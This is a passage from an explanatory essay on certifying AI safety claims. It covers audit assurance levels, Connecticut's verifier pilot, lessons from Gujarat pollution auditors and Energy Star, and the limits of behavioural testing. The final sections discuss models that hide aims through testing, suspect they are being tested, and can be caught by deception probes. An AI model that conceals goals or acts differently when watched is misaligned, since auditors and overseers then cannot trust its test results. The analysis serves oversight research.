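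Such records are useful for checking whether a safeguard was on. Someone who compared an automatic record of which accounts had filters with the public claim could have discovered much sooner that people at Anthropic's data vendors were using its models without filters.

Outsiders also need to know that the model they are using is the one the developer tested. Brundage and colleagues describe an early project, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's statistical "fingerprint" by sending it requests through the same service the public uses. They also want auditors to track how companies use their computing power, since a large unexplained amount could point to an undisclosed model. Both methods can help expose false statements about which models exist or which one is in use, but neither can show that a model is safe.

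### What different audits can support

An audit can mean anything from three weeks of testing to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues divide this range into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | A claim it could support | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
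| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, plus logs, decision records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to every model and process | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
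| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

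METR's review of Anthropic's "low" misalignment rating is closest to AAL-1, because the reviewers relied on the company's own internal report. In an AAL-2 audit, they would have reproduced some of the tests and interviewed staff about what happened in practice.

The levels measure an auditor's confidence, not a product's safety. An auditor with AAL-3 access could be very sure that a company's safeguards were terrible. If companies printed "AAL-3" on their products, many people would probably take it as a high safety grade. Labels should therefore give the auditor's conclusion first and the level second.

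Audits above the lowest level would examine the company as well as the model. A developer might protect its public service well but guard the model's files poorly. A thief who copied the files could run the model without the safeguards, so a favourable audit of the public service would have missed the main danger.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Unlike most customers, an auditor has a list of what the company should disclose and can treat missing information as a bad sign.

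Certification depends on disclosure because nobody can audit a claim such as "safe for general use" until the developer says what would make it false. Outside assessors mostly measure models rather than verify companies' claims, partly because the claims are too vague.

### The case for independent certification

In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argued that independent certification could make careful AI development pay. They rated ten existing schemes, including the EU's rules for high-risk AI. They found that only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gives buyers a strong, recognisable signal. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, scored well for outside checking but had no value as a market signal. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits people.

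Under one proposal, certifiers would examine AI systems as people actually use them, publish comparable results and measure benefits as well as harms. Certificates would come in tiers, as they do in LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A building earns LEED points for energy, water, materials and other qualities, and can qualify at one of four levels without a perfect score in any category.

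That approach suits buildings better than AI safety. A building that wastes water is still safe to enter, but excellent documentation shouldn't earn a certificate for an AI system that readily helps people make weapons. The proposal does include a minimum standard for risk, but whether it would exclude such a system depends on how high certifiers set it. The label should also report benefits separately. A medical chatbot could help thousands of patients and still be easy to trick into giving dangerous advice, and a combined grade would hide this.

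One objection to certification is that nobody can yet make the measurements it would require. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers would only need to standardise and check them. This greatly understates the work, because each company designed its tests for its own models and thresholds. Making the results comparable would require common tests, which developers have not managed to agree on so far.

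Another objection is that elected governments should set safety standards. One reply is that certification can begin while legislators are still catching up. This is reasonable as long as the certificate doesn't become an excuse for having no law, and legislators could later adopt tests that certifiers had already tried.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut plans to test a form of independent certification under the same Act that covers AI subscriptions. From October 2027, its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models for risks such as injury, property damage and loss of privacy. The pilot ends in March 2031.

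The Connecticut General Assembly let each organisation that applies to be a verifier propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with measurements, targets and a plan for continued monitoring. The department then decides which applicants to approve. Fathom, a group that promotes this model, described the scheme as voluntary and said that verifiers would check products against safety standards "set by the state", which would give them much less freedom. According to OLR, an earlier version would have had verifiers check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

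Suppose one verifier allows one harmful answer per 1,000 test conversations and another allows ten. A model that gives eight would pass only with the second, and its developer could advertise it as "verified". Buyers would need to know which verifier approved it and how strict that verifier was. The Act requires participation to be "transparent to the public", but it doesn't explicitly require verifiers to publish their definitions of acceptable risk.

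The Act does deal well with some other problems. Verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use. The state can remove a verifier if its process is misleading, or if a model it approved causes the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

A certificate also gives a developer modest legal protection, much less than FSIS approval gives a poultry company. The developer can present the certificate as evidence in a lawsuit over injury or property damage, but only if it covers that kind of harm. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general, and loses the protection if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

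The pilot's main weaknesses are a lack of money and time. The department must run it "within available appropriations" and evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. That may be long enough to find out whether developers take part, but not whether certified models cause fewer serious accidents. The Act requires verifiers to have a policy on conflicts of interest, but doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying them.

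### Who should pay the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited how long one firm could audit the same factory, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

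The audits were still unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some readings. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, but standard audits cited only 7%.

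The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

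Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut this to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new system. Since the auditors were the same, this suggests that the incentives made the difference.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its regular system, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

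Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still file a false report. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business.

AI certifiers could copy much of this. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests, and developers could pay for audits through a common fund. Ten developers contributing $1 million each a year could fund roughly ten basic AAL-2 audits. Even the smallest developers with full duties under California's SB 53 could probably afford that contribution.

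Unlike a pollution reading, though, a judgement that risk is "low" has no correct answer, so a second team can check the test results behind it more easily than the judgement itself. There are also few qualified auditors to assign. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

Developers also have leverage over auditors because they control access to their models. Even if a central fund paid auditors' fees, a developer could punish a critical auditor by denying it access to the next release. Auditors would therefore need a guaranteed right of access as well.

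Insurers could pay for audits instead, and they have good reason to want accurate ones because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would probably work best for ordinary accidents. A catastrophe could cost more than an insurer can pay, and an insurer that would go bankrupt either way has less reason to estimate the loss accurately.

### Self-declaration with checks

Outside certification isn't always necessary. Under some labels, companies declare that their own products meet a standard, and officials or rivals check later. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, used to work largely this way.

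*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, set up four fake companies and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 fake products. The programme approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real businesses then contacted two of the fake companies to ask about buying their products.

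The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Its controls worked for two of those four, which required verification by a firm that Energy Star had chosen. For another, investigators got round the requirement by certifying that the product met a safety standard. As in Gujarat, the checks worked better when the company under review did not control them.

The sting tested only how products got the label. GAO did not examine the tests of products already on sale or the complaints from rivals, which officials said kept standards up. Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble* noted that the Environmental Protection Agency promised improvements soon after the sting. Since 2011, the agency has required laboratory testing and certification by an outside body before a product can carry the label. Certifiers also retest some models each year. Manufacturers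 still choose and pay their certifiers, but a false claim is risky because a rival can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses.

Europe's CE marking relies heavily on self-declaration. For many products, including most toys, the manufacturer does its own testing and adds the letters "CE". National authorities can later demand its records, test products from shops and order a recall. Riskier products, such as many medical devices, need approval from an outside body first. Under the EU's AI Act, developers will similarly be able to assess most "high-risk" AI systems themselves.

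CE marking is cheap for honest companies, but a dangerous product may be on sale for months before any official tests it. That delay may be acceptable for the talking bear, because an inspector can buy one, find the fault in an afternoon and order a recall. It is much less acceptable for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the damage could be irreversible, or for a company's internal safeguards, because an inspector cannot buy them and test them.

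### Early standards, small firms and lenient certifiers

Officials who set a standard too early may lock in bad tests. Wasi and colleagues suggest dividing the standard into separate modules with version numbers, so that standard-setters can replace one part without rewriting the rest. This is better than waiting indefinitely, but it could also hide changes in how strict the tests are. If version 3 of a test is easier than version 2, a model can pass it without being as safe as the models that passed version 2. Standard-setters could reduce this risk by running a few older models through each new version and publishing their old and new scores.

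Large companies may also shape a standard to suit themselves, because they have the staff to attend committees and can favour tests that their own products already pass or that require expensive tools. A standard developed with industry involvement can still have value, as Perdue's definition of "pasture raised" showed. Open meetings, free testing software and committee seats for people who don't work for developers would make it harder for large companies to skew a standard.

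Small firms would struggle to pay for a full audit. At $300,000, the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost 6% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $5 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product. The rules should therefore match the requirement to the danger. A small company that uses someone else's model to summarise invoices could disclose the model's version and rely on its developer's certificate, provided that it hasn't retrained the model or removed its safeguards. A small company with a model that could design dangerous viruses should have to pay for an audit, or get help paying for one, because the company's size doesn't make the model less dangerous.

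Certifiers might also compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. In Connecticut, a developer could look for whichever of the five verifiers had the definition of acceptable risk that was easiest to meet.

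Assigning verifiers at random would remove that choice, but they would need a common standard. If their definitions differed, a developer's result would depend partly on which verifier it was assigned. A second safeguard is a body that oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest one that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

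### What behavioural tests cannot certify

Even an honest, well-paid auditor may not be able to verify some claims. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that tests of what a model does cannot establish that it has no hidden aims. A model that conceals such an aim throughout testing produces the same results as a model that never had one, however many such tests are run.

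They accept behavioural tests for some claims. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because the tester sees the model use it. Tests can also set reasonable limits on bias or on errors in a well-defined task. It is harder for tests to show that something, such as deception, is absent when the model might have a reason to hide it.

The argument is strictly correct only for a model that never reveals its hidden aim. If a model with a hidden aim reveals it in one test out of 100, the chance that it gets through 500 independent tests without doing so is about 0.7%, and 500 clean results would be good evidence that a model has no such aim. If the model never reveals its aim, 500 clean results are no evidence at all. Auditors don't know which kind of model they have, and newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

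Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to look inside models as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool for finding patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Auditors could also compare a model's internal activity before and after training. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which independent auditors usually don't get.

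The probes' results are impressive, but the probes would be less useful if deception were rare. Suppose 100 out of a million answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would catch 95 deceptive answers but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Auditors could use the warnings to decide what to examine more closely, but not as proof of deception. A probe trained on known kinds of deception might also miss a new kind. Seth and Sankarapu themselves conclude that methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

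Auditors can limit what they certify to what their tests support. They can support the claim "We found no deception in 5,000 tests, and the model appeared to suspect a test in most of them," but not "This model does not deceive." They can also certify protections that work even if a model has hidden aims, such as restrictions on which systems it can access. Customers may find the narrower claim less reassuring, and that is appropriate because it reflects how much the auditor knows.

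### Matching the rules to the failures

The costs in this table are rough comparisons between the rules.

| Rule | Main failure it addresses | How a company could get round it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and exclusions beside the claim | Misunderstood meaning | Choose a narrow or confusing explanation | Very low |
| Numbers on a common scale | Poor comparability | Train the model for the test | Moderate, mainly for designing good tests |
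| Reserved terms | Misunderstood meaning and poor comparability | Switch to a word nobody has reserved | Low, once someone has agreed on a minimum |
| Date, model version and expiry | Claims that are no longer true | Call every change minor | Low |
| Signed records and tamper-evident logs | Altered or deleted evidence | Leave bad results out of the log | Low for signatures, high for company-wide logs |
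| Self-declaration with later checks | False claims about products that officials can retest | Sell quickly and hope that nobody tests the product | Low for companies, moderate for regulators |
| AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit | False claims, especially those due to error or carelessness | Hide problems outside the auditor's sample | About $300,000 to over $1 million |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Deliberately false claims | Tamper with the monitoring, or invent a new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |
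| Verifiers with their own standards | False claims, but not poor comparability | Choose the most lenient verifier | Depends on the verifier |
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks | Auditors who favour their clients | Withhold access or bribe the auditor | Moderate |
| Tests of a model's inner workings | Hidden aims that behavioural tests can miss | Refuse access to the model's weights | High, and the methods are still immature |
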